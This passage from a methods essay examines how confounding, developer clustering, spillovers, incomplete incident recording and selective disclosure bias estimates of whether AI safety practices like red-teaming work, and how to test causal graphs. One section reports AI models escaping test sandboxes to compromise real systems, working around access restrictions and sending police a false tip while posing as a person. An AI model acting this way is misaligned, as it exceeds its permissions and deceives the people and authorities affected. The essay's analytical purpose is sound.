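These developers differ from the large US companies in ways that also affect incidents. For example, many publish their models' weights. Suppose red-teaming has no effect, and that closed models are all red-teamed and have a 40% risk of an incident, while open models are never red-teamed and have a 70% risk. Comparing the two groups would make red-teaming appear to reduce the risk by 30 percentage points. Adjusting for open weights would remove this error, but neither group would contain both models that were red-teamed and models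 that weren't. Adjusting for country or the local press also makes the comparison fairer but leaves fewer models to compare.

It is also hard to establish that a developer lacks a practice. The agent index found a safety framework for only one of five agents from Chinese companies, but it notes that the others may not document their compliance publicly. An agent built on another company's model may also benefit from that company's red-teaming, even if its own developer has done none.

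Small developers can stand in for large ones only if the practice works the same way at both scales, which the regression implicitly assumes. The data are better used to study small developers themselves, by comparing those that have the practice with those that don't. A legislature would need that comparison to decide whether to extend California's rules to companies with less than $500 million in revenue.

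### Few developers, many models

Models from one company share staff, training data and safeguards, so a weakness in one is likely to exist in the next. Let ρ be the correlation between the outcomes of two models from the same developer after adjustment, and suppose that n models come from developers with m models each. If each outcome has variance σ², the variance of the average is

(σ² / n) × [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

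The second term in the brackets is there because each model is correlated with m − 1 others. The models therefore carry as much information about the average as this number of independent ones:

n / [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

Suppose 20 developers have released 10 models each, and ρ is the correlation between outcomes for models from the same developer. If ρ is 0.5, the effective sample size is 200 / (1 + 9 × 0.5), or about 36. If ρ is 0.1, it is about 105. Both values are guesses, because nobody has measured ρ for AI incidents. More releases from the same developers add little, because the effective sample size can't exceed the number of developers divided by ρ. If ρ is 0.5, that limit is 40 for all 20 developers and eight for the four that report outside testing.

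If each developer uses the practice on all of its models or on none, standard errors grow by a factor of about 2.3, the square root of 5.5. The estimate of −12.5 points from the original 200 models would then have a 95% interval from about −44 to +19 points, instead of −26 to +1.

Zhu faced the same problem in *Silent Revision* (2026), with real data on how developers explain changes to their frameworks. The 392 changes came from only eight pairs of successive versions, so Zhu compared prose explanations with itemized ones by shuffling the labels of the eight pairs in all 56 possible ways. This gave a p-value of 0.13 for the difference, while a test that treated the changes as independent gave 0.10.

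The same approach shows how little we can learn from nine developers. There are 126 ways to choose the four with outside testing, so if those four had the four lowest incident rates, the one-sided p-value would be only 1/126. But this calculation treats Anthropic and DeepSeek as interchangeable, ignoring differences in country and open weights. Among the five US-owned companies, only xAI reports no outside testing, so there are just five possible arrangements. Even if xAI had the highest incident rate of the five, the p-value would be 20%.

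### Practices adopted together

The four companies that report outside testing also have safety frameworks. All four took part in the pilot exercise behind METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which assessed risks from AI agents that the companies use internally. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that many frameworks describe a similar combination of threat modelling, red-teaming and tests for dangerous capabilities.

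If two practices always occur together, the records show only their joint effect. Suppose that the 20 small deployments with red-teaming also monitor users' accounts, and that the other 80 do neither. The five-point reduction might come entirely from red-teaming or entirely from monitoring, or red-teaming might prevent eight points of risk while monitoring adds three, perhaps by making staff complacent. If a few models have only one of the practices, separate estimates are possible but very imprecise. In a linear regression, a correlation of 0.95 between two practices multiplies the variance of each estimated effect by 1 / (1 − 0.95²), or about ten, so 200 models give estimates about as precise as 20 would if the practices were uncorrelated.

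Estimating the effect of the whole bundle avoids this problem and may be enough for a regulator who plans to require all of it. But a company with a limited budget couldn't use that estimate to decide which part to pay for.

### When one developer's safeguards protect another

So far, we have assumed that each model's risk depends only on its own developer's practice. Susmann and colleagues list this as a basic assumption called *consistency*, also known as the stable unit treatment value assumption. It fails if one developer's safeguards also make other developers' models safer. Suppose every model would have a 10% risk if nobody used red teams. Half of the developers then hire red teams, which lowers their models' risk to 5%, and publish the attacks the teams found. The other developers block those attacks, which lowers their models' risk to 7%. Comparing the two groups shows a benefit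 of two percentage points, but red-teaming has lowered the average risk by four points, from 10% to 6%.

Spillovers can also exaggerate the benefit. If criminals move from the tested models to the untested ones, the risk might fall to 5% for the tested models and rise to 15% for the untested ones. The comparison then shows a ten-point benefit, although the average risk is still 10% and red-teaming has prevented no harm.

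Both kinds seem likely for AI. Apollo Research tested models for OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, and a tester that learns a new attack on one model will presumably try it on the next. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) calls for incident reporting that turns individual findings into protection across platforms. That would be good for users but would make the developers harder to compare. Competition also links developers, because some frameworks let a company relax its safeguards if its rivals don't have similar ones. One developer's decision to drop a practice could then raise the risk from other companies' models.

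An analyst can allow for the effect of competitors' practices by giving each model a potential outcome Y(a, g), where a is its developer's practice and g is the share of competitors with the practice. But g is nearly the same for all developers that compete in one market at one time. To estimate its effect, the analyst has to compare separate markets or different years, and the models' capabilities also differ between years. China and the United States may be separate enough for a study of fraud in the local language, but probably not for a study of cyberattacks, since an attacker anywhere can download an open model.

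## What happens when harms and safety practices are known only if disclosed?

Outsiders often learn about an incident or a safety practice only if a developer, a journalist or a victim makes it public. This can bias an estimate even if the analyst has adjusted for every common cause and has plenty of models to compare. Incidents may go unrecorded, more often for some developers than for others. Developers may claim practices they don't follow, or leave out some that they do. Models whose developers publish nothing may be missing from the data. Each of these problems is represented by a different causal graph and needs a different remedy.

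### From an incident to a record

Let Y* = 1 if a model has a recorded incident, while Y = 1 still means that it has any incident, recorded or not. The graph for uneven recording adds the arrows Y → Y* and A → Y*. The arrow from the safety practice (A) means that the probability of an incident being recorded depends on the practice, perhaps because the developer learns from red-teaming what to watch for after release. Attention to safety (L) can also make recording differ between models with and without the practice, through the path A ← L → Y*.

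Mengesha and colleagues point out that databases built from news reports capture only a fraction of all harm by AI. To get into such a database, an incident has to pass six filters, and developers may differ at each one:

| Filter | What has to happen | Why developers may differ |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | Somebody notices the harm | Some developers monitor their models more closely |
| Attribution | Somebody connects the harm to an AI model | Sometimes only the developer's logs show which model was involved |
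| Recording | Somebody writes it down | Company lawyers may discourage written records of harm |
| Disclosure | The record becomes public | Some developers publish reports on misuse and others don't |
| Capture | A database picks up the public record | The press pays most attention to large companies in English-speaking countries |
| Scope | The event fits the database's definition | Some products cause harm that never amounts to a single event |

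Small differences compound across filters. If each of the six filters lets through 90% of incidents for models with the practice and 80% for the others, the probabilities that an incident is recorded are 0.9⁶ ≈ 53% and 0.8⁶ ≈ 26%. For the same number of actual incidents, about twice as many then reach the data for models with the practice, although the rates at each filter differ by only 10 percentage points.

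Developers can differ a lot in how many incidents they detect, let alone disclose. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of generative AI cloud services in which humans, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3% of the incidents. A developer without an easy way for users to complain could miss many of those. Trout and colleagues note that companies that invest more in detection find more violations.

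Some harms are hard to record regardless of who developed the model. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), a study of 1,331 incidents involving children, warns that incident databases over-represent acute, alarming events that attract legal attention. A child's growing dependence on a chatbot rarely produces an event that anyone could report. If a safety practice mainly prevented that kind of harm, its benefit would hardly appear in the data.

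### What uneven recording does to the estimate

Let π₁ be the recording probability for incidents involving models with the practice, and π₀ the probability for the rest. If there are no false records, the recorded risk in each group is the true risk times the recording probability, so

recorded risk ratio = true risk ratio × π₁ / π₀

In the invented data set of 200 models, the records included every incident. After adjustment for scale, the risk was 22.5% with the practice and 35% without it, a ratio of 0.64. Suppose instead that the records include 80% of incidents with the practice and 40% of those without it. The adjusted risks become 0.8 × 22.5% = 18% and 0.4 × 35% = 14%. A practice that prevents more than a third of incidents now seems to raise the risk by four percentage points. In this example, the estimated effect changes sign whenever incidents with the practice are more than 35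 / 22.5 = 1.56 times as likely to be recorded as incidents without it.

Uneven recording can cancel the effect at a lower strength than unmeasured confounding can. *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems* (2026) recommends the *E-value*, the smallest strength at which an unmeasured confounder could fully explain an observed risk ratio (RR). The formula is RR + √(RR × (RR − 1)), and for a protective effect the analyst first takes the reciprocal of the ratio. In the invented data, the reciprocal is 1 / 0.64 = 1.56, which gives an E-value of about 2.5. To account for the whole effect, attention to safety would have to make the practice at least 2.5 times as likely and reduce the risk of incidents by a factor of at least 2.5, while recording would only have to differ by a factor of 1.56.

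The same paper suggests Manski's worst-case bounds, which widen as the share of unreported incidents grows. If the recorded risks are 18% with the practice and 14% without it, and an analyst assumes only that at least 40% of incidents are recorded in each group, the true risk is between 18% and 45% with the practice and between 14% and 35% without it. The practice could therefore do anything from lowering the risk by 17 percentage points to raising it by 31.

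The simple formula ignores false records and multiple incidents per model. The databases accept alleged harms, so some records may be false. If every true incident were recorded but 5% of the models without an incident also had a false record, the adjusted risks would be 26.4% and 38.3%, and the ratio would move from 0.64 to 0.69. A model may also have many incidents. If it has ten, each with an independent 40% chance of being recorded, the chance that at least one is recorded is 99.4%. For popular models, uneven recording therefore has little effect on a yes-or-no outcome but fully affects a count of incidents, although the yes-or-no outcome is also least informative for these models.

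### Incidents that turn up in a search

Anthropic's disclosures in 2026 show how much the number of known incidents can depend on the effort to find them. In July, the company announced that its models had broken into real systems during cybersecurity tests that were supposed to have no internet access (Axios, *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing*, 2026). OpenAI had already disclosed an incident of its own.

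Anthropic found three incidents by running an AI-assisted search over about 141,000 transcripts of its tests. That search missed a set of transcripts from other tests that also had internet access. Staff came across the set in August while gathering material for the evaluator METR, and found a fourth incident in it, from January. The company then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. An initial scan for signs of internet access flagged 9.2 million, which Claude reviewed. The wider search found the same four incidents and no others as severe.

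Milder cases followed in October. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) sorts the cases identified so far into four categories. In one category, Claude submitted a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have. In another, it worked around a restriction to reach data behind a token or a fee. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic considers the real-world impact minimal. It did not name the organizations, partly at their request, which makes it harder for a database editor to match these cases with reports from elsewhere.

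Philadelphia's police said that their website had received a false tip about a homicide from an Anthropic model, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police say website received "false homicide tip" from Anthropic AI* (2026). Anthropic told the department about the tip on 7 October. Landymore (2026), in *Police Furious After an Anthropic AI Model Submitted a Bogus Tip*, reports that the model had posed as a person who might know something about the case, and that the police heard nothing from the company for months. If Anthropic had never told them, the police would probably have assumed that the tip came from a crank, and no incident database would have an entry for it.

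All of these events happened in testing or internal use, so a study of deployed models would leave them out. But deployed models produce far more conversations than tests do, and developers differ in how thoroughly they search those conversations. If a rival's models did the same things but the rival never searched 141,000 transcripts, the public record could include none of those incidents.

### Why developers stay silent

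Companies report few of the recorded incidents they are responsible for. Of the 1,901 incidents that Allmendinger and colleagues could match to filings with the US securities regulator, the companies reported 33, or 1.7%. This figure counts only reports in those filings, so it leaves out blog posts like Anthropic's. *From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025) studied 962 incidents in the AI Incident Database, whose editors began marking official responses from developers and deployers in 2023. Only 5.8% of the incidents added since then have such a response.

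Legal liability gives companies a reason to disclose little about harm. McGregor (2026), in *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem*, points out that nobody can sue for damages without establishing a harm, and that a court may order a company to hand over written records of harm. McGregor, who founded the AI Incident Database, cites a March 2026 trial in which a jury found Meta and Google liable for social media addiction while about 2,000 similar lawsuits were pending. Many companies collect complaints and bug reports but avoid calling them incidents.

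McGregor advises companies to record incidents internally and have their own lawyers turn them into engineering requirements without adding liability. A company that follows this advice could prevent more harm but publish less about its incidents. If companies with red teams were especially likely to follow it, π₁ would be lower than π₀ and red-teaming would look better than it is. So an analyst can't assume that careful developers have the fullest public records.

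Among the largest developers, though, there are signs that those with safety practices also disclose more incidents. In late 2025, the Future of Life Institute found no framework for reporting serious incidents at Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta or xAI. But Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had published detailed reports on how criminals and governments misused their models, and xAI had not. Those three also report outside testing of their models, while xAI doesn't specify whether it had any. Each misuse report can add several incidents to the public record of a developer that uses outside testing.

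### Reporting laws

The main laws that require developers to report incidents stood as follows in mid-2026:

| Law | Who must report | What they must report | Recipient and deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Providers and deployers | Serious incidents, such as a death, serious harm to health or a breach of fundamental-rights law | National authorities; 2 days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, 10 for a death, 15 otherwise |
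| EU AI Act, general-purpose models with systemic risk | Providers | Serious incidents | The EU's AI Office; 2 to 15 days under the Code of Practice, and a final report within 60 days of resolution |
| California's SB 53 | Frontier developers | Critical safety incidents | The state's Office of Emergency Services; 15 days, or 24 hours to an appropriate authority if people are in imminent danger |
| New York's RAISE Act | Frontier developers | Critical safety incidents, as California defines them | Duties begin in 2027 |

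None of these laws requires the reports to become public. Mengesha and colleagues also say that reports under the EU act go to different authorities, and that nobody has a mandate to combine them. An outside analyst can therefore expect little new data from these laws, although a regulator with access to the reports could run a study that outsiders can't.

Even that regulator would see only a narrow range of harm. In California, a critical safety incident must involve a model deceiving its developer, harm from a catastrophic risk, or death or injury caused by loss of control of a model or by stolen or tampered-with weights. Fatal medical advice from an ordinary chatbot to one user would probably not qualify. An earlier version of New York's act would have been narrower still, since it required at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or a billion dollars in damage.

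Mengesha and colleagues wrote in May 2026 that no other jurisdiction required reports on AI incidents. The Future of Life Institute's survey suggests that China is an exception, because its 2023 rules require providers to report unlawful AI-generated content and misuse to the authorities, though those rules are mainly about controlling information. In the United States, H.R. 9333, a bill introduced in June 2026, would define kinds of AI incident and seek a path to federal reporting.

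A duty to report can make developers disclose known harms at more similar rates, but it has less effect on detection, because developers can't report harm they haven't noticed. A strict duty with weak monitoring requirements may even give companies a reason not to look for harm. EU rules also require some monitoring after release but, as Mengesha and colleagues note, don't specify how developers should analyse what they collect.

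### When reporting bias cancels out

Incomplete records are harmless to a risk ratio if the recording probability is the same with and without the practice, because π₁ / π₀ is then one. This equality only has to hold within each group that the analyst compares. Suppose that 80% of incidents in large deployments and 40% of those in small ones reach the records, whether or not the model has the practice. The invented data would then look like this:

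| Deployment | Recorded risk with the practice | Recorded risk without it | Ratio | True ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large | 32% | 48% | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Small | 2% | 4% | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The ratio at each scale is exactly right here, even though journalists watch large developers more closely. The average reduction in recorded risk is still too small, at nine points instead of 12.5, because some of the incidents that the practice prevented would never have been recorded.

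A similar rule applies to trends. The proportional change in recorded incidents from one year to the next is the true proportional change multiplied by the ratio of the two years' recording probabilities, so the recording probability cancels out if it stays constant. If one developer's records contain 80% of its incidents and another's contain 40%, and both halve their incidents from 100 to 50, the recorded incidents also halve, from 80 to 40 for the first developer and from 40 to 20 for the second. This is why Mengesha and colleagues prefer trends to absolute numbers.

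Estimating the effect of a safety practice, however, requires the bias to stay constant while the developer adopts the practice. Suppose a company hires a red team and opens a hotline for users in the same month. Its incidents fall from 100 to 50, but the probability that an incident is recorded rises from 40% to 80%. The records show 40 incidents both before and after, so the red team appears to have achieved nothing. The analyst would need to measure the change in recording, for example from records of harms that red-teaming can't affect.

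Incident recording also changes for reasons unrelated to any one developer. Trout and colleagues describe two opposite trends in the AI Incident Database. Growing public interest in AI leads to more reports, but individual incidents attract less coverage as AI becomes routine. They suspect the second effect is much larger. Kumar and colleagues note that media attention, regulation, product adoption and researchers' tools all change over time. A single independent research site supplies the largest block of sources in their registry of agent incidents, so if that site closed, agents might seem to have become safer. Reporting bias is more likely to stay stable over a few months in one database than over several years or across a change of source.

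### Practices on paper

An analyst who records red-teaming from published documents observes the stated practice, A*, rather than the actual practice, A. In the simplest graph, A* depends only on A and random errors, which usually shrink the estimated effect. A bigger problem arises if the graph also has an arrow from Y to A*, meaning that an incident changes what the public learns about the practice.

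The invented data can show how much this matters. Suppose that half of the models without the practice have documents claiming it. Among large deployments, ten of the 20 models without the practice then join the 80 that have it. Those 90 models have 32 + 6 = 38 with an incident, a risk of 42% instead of 40%. The same calculation for small deployments and for other errors gives these results:

| What the documents get wrong | Adjusted effect |
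|---|---|
| Nothing | −12.5 points |
| Half of the models without the practice claim to have it | −9.7 points |
| Half of the models with the practice don't mention it | −5.6 points |
| Half of the models with the practice don't mention it, except that all those with an incident do | +15.2 points |

In the last row, developers that have just had an incident defend themselves by describing the tests they carried out, while half of the others don't disclose theirs. Among large deployments, the models with a stated practice are all 32 that had an incident and 24 of the 48 that didn't, so their risk appears to be 57%. The analyst can prevent this reversal, though not the other errors, by coding the practice only from documents that the developer published before the release.

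Documents from before the release can also be hard to interpret, because developers change them. Zhu measured how often they do so without telling readers by tracing 710 commitments across successive public versions of twelve developers' safety frameworks. A change counted as material if it altered a commitment's scope, threshold, responsible person, strength, disclosure or consequences. Zhu then checked whether readers could have learned of the change from the developer's own announcement or changelog.

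A reader relying on developers' accounts of their revisions would usually not learn what had changed. Developers published some account of what was new for eight revisions, which contained 392 material changes. The accounts omitted 118 of these changes (30%). For another 134 (34%), they mentioned the commitment or its general type but did not make clear what had changed. The remaining 36% counted as announced. xAI published no account for any of its four revisions.

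Across all twelve revisions, 75% of the 306 changes to existing commitments weakened them, removed them or moved them to another document. Developers failed to properly announce 70% of the changes in this group, compared with 52% of the changes that strengthened a commitment. An analyst who relied on announcements would therefore tend to credit developers with stricter practices than their frameworks contain.

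In its first framework, OpenAI committed to "continue to enable external research and government access". The second version has only an optional clause on third-party evaluation, and its twelve-item changelog doesn't mention the difference. A study that coded the commitment only from the first version would be wrong about every model released after the change. Developers also replaced nine files without changing the web address or version number, and two of those replacements made material changes. The analyst needs a copy of each framework as it stood on the day each model was released, which the developer's current website may not provide.

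Zhu's percentages depend on judgements about what counts as an announcement. A Claude model did the first round of coding and Zhu settled the disputes, but no other person coded the changes independently. Two other Claude models coded a sample of 50 commitments and put the share of poorly announced changes at 52% and 55%, compared with 58% under Zhu's codes. These figures are close enough to trust the general picture, though models from one family may make the same mistakes.

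The study examined documents rather than conduct, so it doesn't measure what share of the developers that claim to use a red team don't actually use one. An analyst would need that share to correct the estimate for false claims.

The law helps a little here. SB 53 requires large developers to publish a materially modified framework and a justification for the changes within 30 days. The EU's Code of Practice calls for a changelog and gives developers five business days to send the update to the AI Office. Zhu argues that a company can satisfy both with a general explanation, and proposes requiring it to list each changed commitment and say whether it became stronger or weaker. Such a list would let an analyst date a change in A* to a particular revision.

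### Developers that publish nothing

In the third graph, A → D ← Y, both the practice (A) and the incidents (Y) affect whether a developer publishes anything about a model (D = 1 if it does). D is a collider, and an analyst who can study only models with D = 1 has already selected on it.

Take 100 invented models, half of them with a practice that has no effect. In each half, ten models (20%) have an incident. Developers with the practice publish because they want credit for it. Developers whose models had an incident publish because they have to explain themselves. Of the 40 models with neither, only ten have any published information:

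| Practice | Published, with an incident | Published, without an incident | Apparent risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 10 of 10 | 40 of 40 | 10 / 50 = 20% |
| No | 10 of 10 | 10 of 40 | 10 / 20 = 50% |

The useless practice appears to lower the risk by 30 percentage points. Nobody has misreported anything, and every published fact is correct.

Selective disclosure can also make the same useless practice look harmful. Kumar and colleagues observe that developers seldom report safeguards that work. If the 30 models missing from the records all had the practice and no incident, the apparent risks would be 10 / 20 = 50% with the practice and 10 / 50 = 20% without it.

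A short formula shows when selection distorts the comparison. Let s be the share of models with published information in each of the four groups. Selection multiplies the odds ratio by

(s for practice and incident × s for neither) / (s for practice only × s for incident only)

In the first example, this factor is (1 × 0.25) / (1 × 1) = 0.25, and the odds ratio among the published models is 0.25 instead of one. The factor equals one if the practice and the incident each multiply the chance of publication independently. Suppose that developers publish information on 20% of the models with neither, 40% of those with just one and 80% of those with both. The published set then contains 24 models with the practice, of which eight had an incident, and 12 without it, of which four did. The apparent risk is 33% in both groups, which is too high, but the comparison correctly shows no effect. Publication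 depends on both variables in this example too, so the arrows in the graph don't determine whether the comparison is biased, or by how much.

Adjusting for scale doesn't remove selection on publication, because the path A → D ← Y remains open among models of the same scale. Starting with a list of releases that doesn't depend on what developers publish about safety helps more, because the analyst then at least knows how many models are missing. Securities filings would be a poor basis for such a list, because 6,771 of the 9,001 incidents in the data of Allmendinger and colleagues involve no company registered with the US regulator.

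Knowing how many models are missing still leaves a wide range of possible answers. In the first example, an analyst who knew only that 30 models were missing could conclude only that the difference in risk across all 100 lay between a fall of 60 percentage points and a rise of ten. Information about a random sample of the missing models would narrow this range quickly. If the developers of ten randomly chosen missing models agreed to answer questions in confidence, the analyst would learn that all ten had neither the practice nor an incident. Counting each of the ten three times, to represent all 30, would bring the total number of models with neither to 40, and the apparent risk without the practice would return to 10 / 50 = 20%. Developers that have published nothing may not want to answer questions either, so a regulator that can compel answers is better placed to do this than a university.

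## Can the data show that the assumed graph is wrong?

The data can sometimes show that the graph is wrong, because a causal graph rules out certain associations. If one of these appears in the records, either the graph or the records must be wrong. The analyst can find associations to test by looking for missing arrows. If two variables have no arrow between them and no unmeasured common cause, some set of other variables d-separates them, and the two should be independent once the analyst holds that set fixed.

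Take a graph of training compute (C), expected use at release (U), the safety practice (A) and incidents (Y). Compute affects the practice and expected use, expected use affects the practice and incidents, and the practice affects incidents. Only compute and incidents have no arrow between them. To find out what the graph predicts about them, list every path from C to Y and what would block it:

| Path | Blocked by holding fixed |
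|---|---|
| C → A → Y | A |
| C → U → Y | U |
| C → U → A → Y | A or U |
| C → A ← U → Y | U (A is a collider here, so fixing A alone opens the path) |

Fixing both A and U blocks all four paths, so compute should be independent of incidents among models with the same practice and expected use. Within such a group, models with more compute should have incidents as often as those with less.

### What a failed test could mean

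This prediction would fail if unmeasured attention to safety (L) affected both the practice and incidents. The graph would then contain the path C → A ← L → Y, and holding the practice fixed would open it.

In another invented example, all models have the same expected use and the practice has no effect. Half of the models have high compute. Careful developers make half of the models at each compute level, and their models have a 10% risk of an incident, compared with 30% for the others. Careful developers adopt the practice for 90% of their high-compute models and 50% of their low-compute models. Careless developers adopt it for 50% and 10%, respectively.

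| Practice | Compute | Share from careful developers | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | High | 64% | 17.1% |
| Yes | Low | 83% | 13.3% |
| No | High | 17% | 26.7% |
| No | Low | 36% | 22.9% |

High-compute models are 3.8 percentage points riskier both with and without the practice, although compute has no effect on incidents here. A low-compute model with the practice probably has a careful developer, because little else would lead a developer to adopt it. This matters because, in the same table, the useless practice appears to lower the risk by nearly ten percentage points at each level of compute.

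But the test would also fail if compute affected incidents directly, which is quite likely because more capable models can help with more dangerous tasks. If only the arrow C → Y is missing, adjusting for both compute and use still gives the right effect of the practice, but it doesn't if attention to safety is missing. The analyst can't tell from the failed test which of these is the case, and can't run the test again after adding the arrow C → Y, because every pair of variables then has an arrow.

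### Graphs that the same data fit equally well

The graph behind the 200-model example has no missing arrows either. Scale (S) affects the practice and incidents, and the practice affects incidents. Such a graph says only that

P(S, A, Y) = P(S) × P(A | S) × P(Y | A, S)

which is true of any three variables whatsoever, so no records could contradict it.

The invented data would fit just as well if the arrow between scale and the practice ran the other way, perhaps because red-teaming attracts customers. Scale would then be a mediator, so the raw comparison would be the right one, and the practice would raise the risk by 13 points instead of lowering it by 12.5. More data wouldn't help choose between these answers.

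Graphs that imply the same independences are called *equivalent*. *Applied Causal Inference Powered by ML and AI* (2024), a textbook, gives Pearl's rule for finding them. An analyst may reverse arrows as long as this creates no loop and neither creates nor destroys a collider whose two causes have no arrow between them. By this rule, the four-variable graph is one of ten equivalent graphs. Incidents come last, so if developers also choose compute before they decide on the practice or forecast use, dates rule out all but two. In one, expected use affects the practice, so the analyst should adjust for use. In the other, the practice affects expected use, so the analyst should adjust for compute alone. Both graphs pass or fail the same test, so it can't show which is right. A forecast of use made before the practice began would settle which is right, but the analyst has to establish the timing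 separately.

A passed test is therefore weak support for a graph, even with unlimited data. It is weaker still when a hidden cause would barely affect the test result. The test above can detect attention to safety (L) only because compute affects the practice. If it didn't, holding the practice fixed would not open a path from compute to L, and the test would pass however much L distorted the estimate.

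Records of what developers fixed would allow better tests. In the small red-teaming graph described at the start, the practice affects incidents only through the flaws that the developer fixes (F). That graph predicts that scale is independent of fixes given the practice, and that the practice is independent of incidents given fixes and scale. Attention to safety would make the second prediction false through the path A ← L → Y, which doesn't depend on compute. A harmful direct effect, such as published findings that help attackers, would also make it false. But outsiders rarely know what a developer fixed, and neither prediction can be tested without data on F.

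### Running the tests

The R package dagitty, documented in *Package {dagitty}* (Textor, van der Zander and Ankan, 2023), lists the independences that a graph implies and tests them against a data set. It can also list equivalent graphs. If the user marks a variable as unmeasured, the package leaves out the independences that involve that variable. For the chain x → m → y, it lists one testable independence when m is measured and none when m is unmeasured.

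For roughly bell-shaped variables with straight-line relationships, the usual test uses the *partial correlation*, the correlation that remains between two variables after regression has removed what the controls explain. Kalisch and Bühlmann (2008), in *Estimating high-dimensional directed acyclic graphs with the PC-algorithm*, give the standard version. It converts the partial correlation r into z = ½ ln[(1 + r) / (1 − r)] and, at the 5% level, rejects independence if

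√(n − k − 3) × |z| > 1.96

where n is the number of models and k the number of controls. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true partial correlation, the analyst needs about

n = (2.80 / z)² + k + 3

where 2.80 is 1.96 for the 5% level plus 0.84 for the 80% power. A partial correlation of 0.3 gives z = 0.31. With the practice and expected use as the two controls, the analyst needs about 82 + 5 = 87 independent models.

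| True partial correlation | Independent models needed |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 31 |
| 0.3 | 87 |
| 0.2 | 196 |
| 0.1 | 785 |

The figure of 87 models assumes that the models are independent, but models from the same developer are not. If 200 models from 20 developers carried only as much information as 36 independent models, as in the earlier calculation, the chance of detecting a partial correlation of 0.3 would be about 40%.

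The correlation may also be far smaller than 0.3. In the example with careful and careless developers, the partial correlation between compute and incidents is about 0.044, and detecting it would take about 4,000 independent models. With 200 models, the test would reject the assumed graph about 10% of the time, hardly more than the 5% expected by chance if the graph were correct. The test is therefore poor at finding the fault that an analyst should worry about most. In this example, attention to safety cuts the risk from 30% to 10%, and leaving it out of the graph makes a useless practice look very good.

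Incident data aren't normally distributed, so they need other tests. If the outcome is whether a model had an incident, and the practice and use are also categories, the analyst can run a chi-square test of compute against incidents within each combination of practice and use, then add up the results. For counts of incidents, the analyst can fit a count regression on the practice and use and check whether adding compute improves the fit. *A practical method to control spatiotemporal confounding in environmental impact studies* uses similar comparisons between regressions to check the arrows missing from its graph. The dagitty package has a chi-square option for categories, another for mixtures of categories and numbers, and one for curved relationships. It can also test whether a correlation exceeds a chosen tolerance. This is often more sensible than testing whether the correlation is exactly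 zero, because with enough data even a trivial departure from the graph will fail that test.

Shah and Peters (2018) proved in *The Hardness of Conditional Independence Testing and the Generalised Covariance Measure* that if the variable held fixed is continuous, a test that limits false alarms to 5% for every continuous distribution has at most a 5% chance of detecting any real dependence between the other two variables. The analyst therefore has to assume something about the shape of the relationships. Shah and Peters's own test predicts each of the two variables from the one held fixed and checks whether the prediction errors are correlated, so it depends mainly on how good the predictions are.

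Categories avoid the impossibility result, but dividing expected use into "large" and "small" will make a correct graph fail the test, because "large" models with more compute will still tend to have more users and therefore more incidents.

### Many tests and incomplete records

A bigger graph may imply many independences. *Testing Causal Models with Hidden Variables in Polynomial Delay via Conditional Independencies* (2024) gives an example of a graph that implies 35,787, of which only 11 need testing because the rest follow from them. Testing even a short list can produce false alarms. If an analyst tests 20 true independences at the 5% level and the tests are independent, there is a 64% chance that at least one is wrongly rejected.

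*Environmental Noise Exposure and Sleep Habits among Children* reports 165 tests of two versions of a graph, four of them with p-values between 0.04 and 0.05. Chance alone would produce about eight below 0.05, so keeping the graph was reasonable. Many small discrepancies can together be evidence against a graph even if none is significant alone. The environmental impact study checks for this with a global test, Fisher's C, which adds up −2 ln p over all the tests. For example, twenty independent tests that each gave p = 0.2 would together reject the graph with a p-value just under 0.01.

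When a graph fails a test against the data, researchers often add arrows to it. *Assessing the transportability of clinical prediction models for cognitive impairment* added 13, based on the test results and the researchers' own expertise. *Continuous Integration and Software Quality* (2023) likewise starts with a graph from the software engineering literature and adapts it to project data. This is a sensible way to find omissions, but every added arrow removes a prediction, and passing the tests is no evidence for a graph that was revised until it passed them. An analyst of AI models could revise the graph using data on older releases and test it on newer ones. Readers would need to see the graph from before and after the revision. Textor (2015) complains in *Drawing and Analyzing Causal DAGs with DAGitty* that many articles mention using a causal graph but never show it.

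Errors in the records can also make a correct graph look wrong. Suppose that among models with the practice, 80% of high-compute models and 20% of low-compute models have high use. The risk of an incident is 40% with high use and 10% with low use, and compute affects the risk only through use. If the records are wrong about use for one model in five, then among models recorded as having high use, the risk is 38% for high-compute models and 25% for low-compute models. This false difference of 13 points is more than three times as large as the one that attention to safety produced.

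Uneven recording can mislead the test in either direction:

| Graph | True risk, high and low compute | Recording probability | Recorded risk | Test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 20% and 20% | 80% and 40% | 16% and 8% | Tends to fail |
| Wrong | 20% and 16% | 60% and 75% | 12% and 12% | Tends to pass |

The first row could arise because journalists follow the most advanced models closely, and the second because large developers' lawyers keep more incidents quiet.

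Missing values cause a similar problem. Developers seldom publish forecasts of use, so an analyst may want to estimate them. Robinson and Lall (2026) show in *PAIR-CI* that when systematic errors in such estimates leave a false association, more data make the test more likely to reject a true independence. In their simulations, existing tests of this kind gave false alarms 28–45% of the time when the chance that a value was missing depended on the value itself. Data on AI models are probably missing in this way, because developers are most secretive about their largest systems. Dropping the models with missing values instead can introduce selection bias.

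Robinson and Lall's remedy is to predict one of the two variables twice from the same filled-in data, once with the other variable and once with a scrambled copy of it. Errors in the filled-in values then affect both predictions and largely cancel. This kept the pooled false-alarm rate at or below 3.6%, but it can't restore incidents that nobody recorded.

### Learning the graph from data

*Causal discovery* algorithms estimate the graph from the records. The PC algorithm, which Kalisch and Bühlmann study, starts with a link between every pair of variables. It deletes a link if a test finds the two variables independent, first with nothing held fixed, then with one neighbouring variable held fixed, then with two, and so on. It then uses colliders to find the direction of some of the remaining links. The algorithm assumes that there are no unmeasured common causes and that no effects cancel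 out exactly (*faithfulness*). Even with infinite data, it can only narrow the answer to a set of equivalent graphs. In Kalisch and Bühlmann's simulations, where these assumptions held, 91% of the links it found were real.

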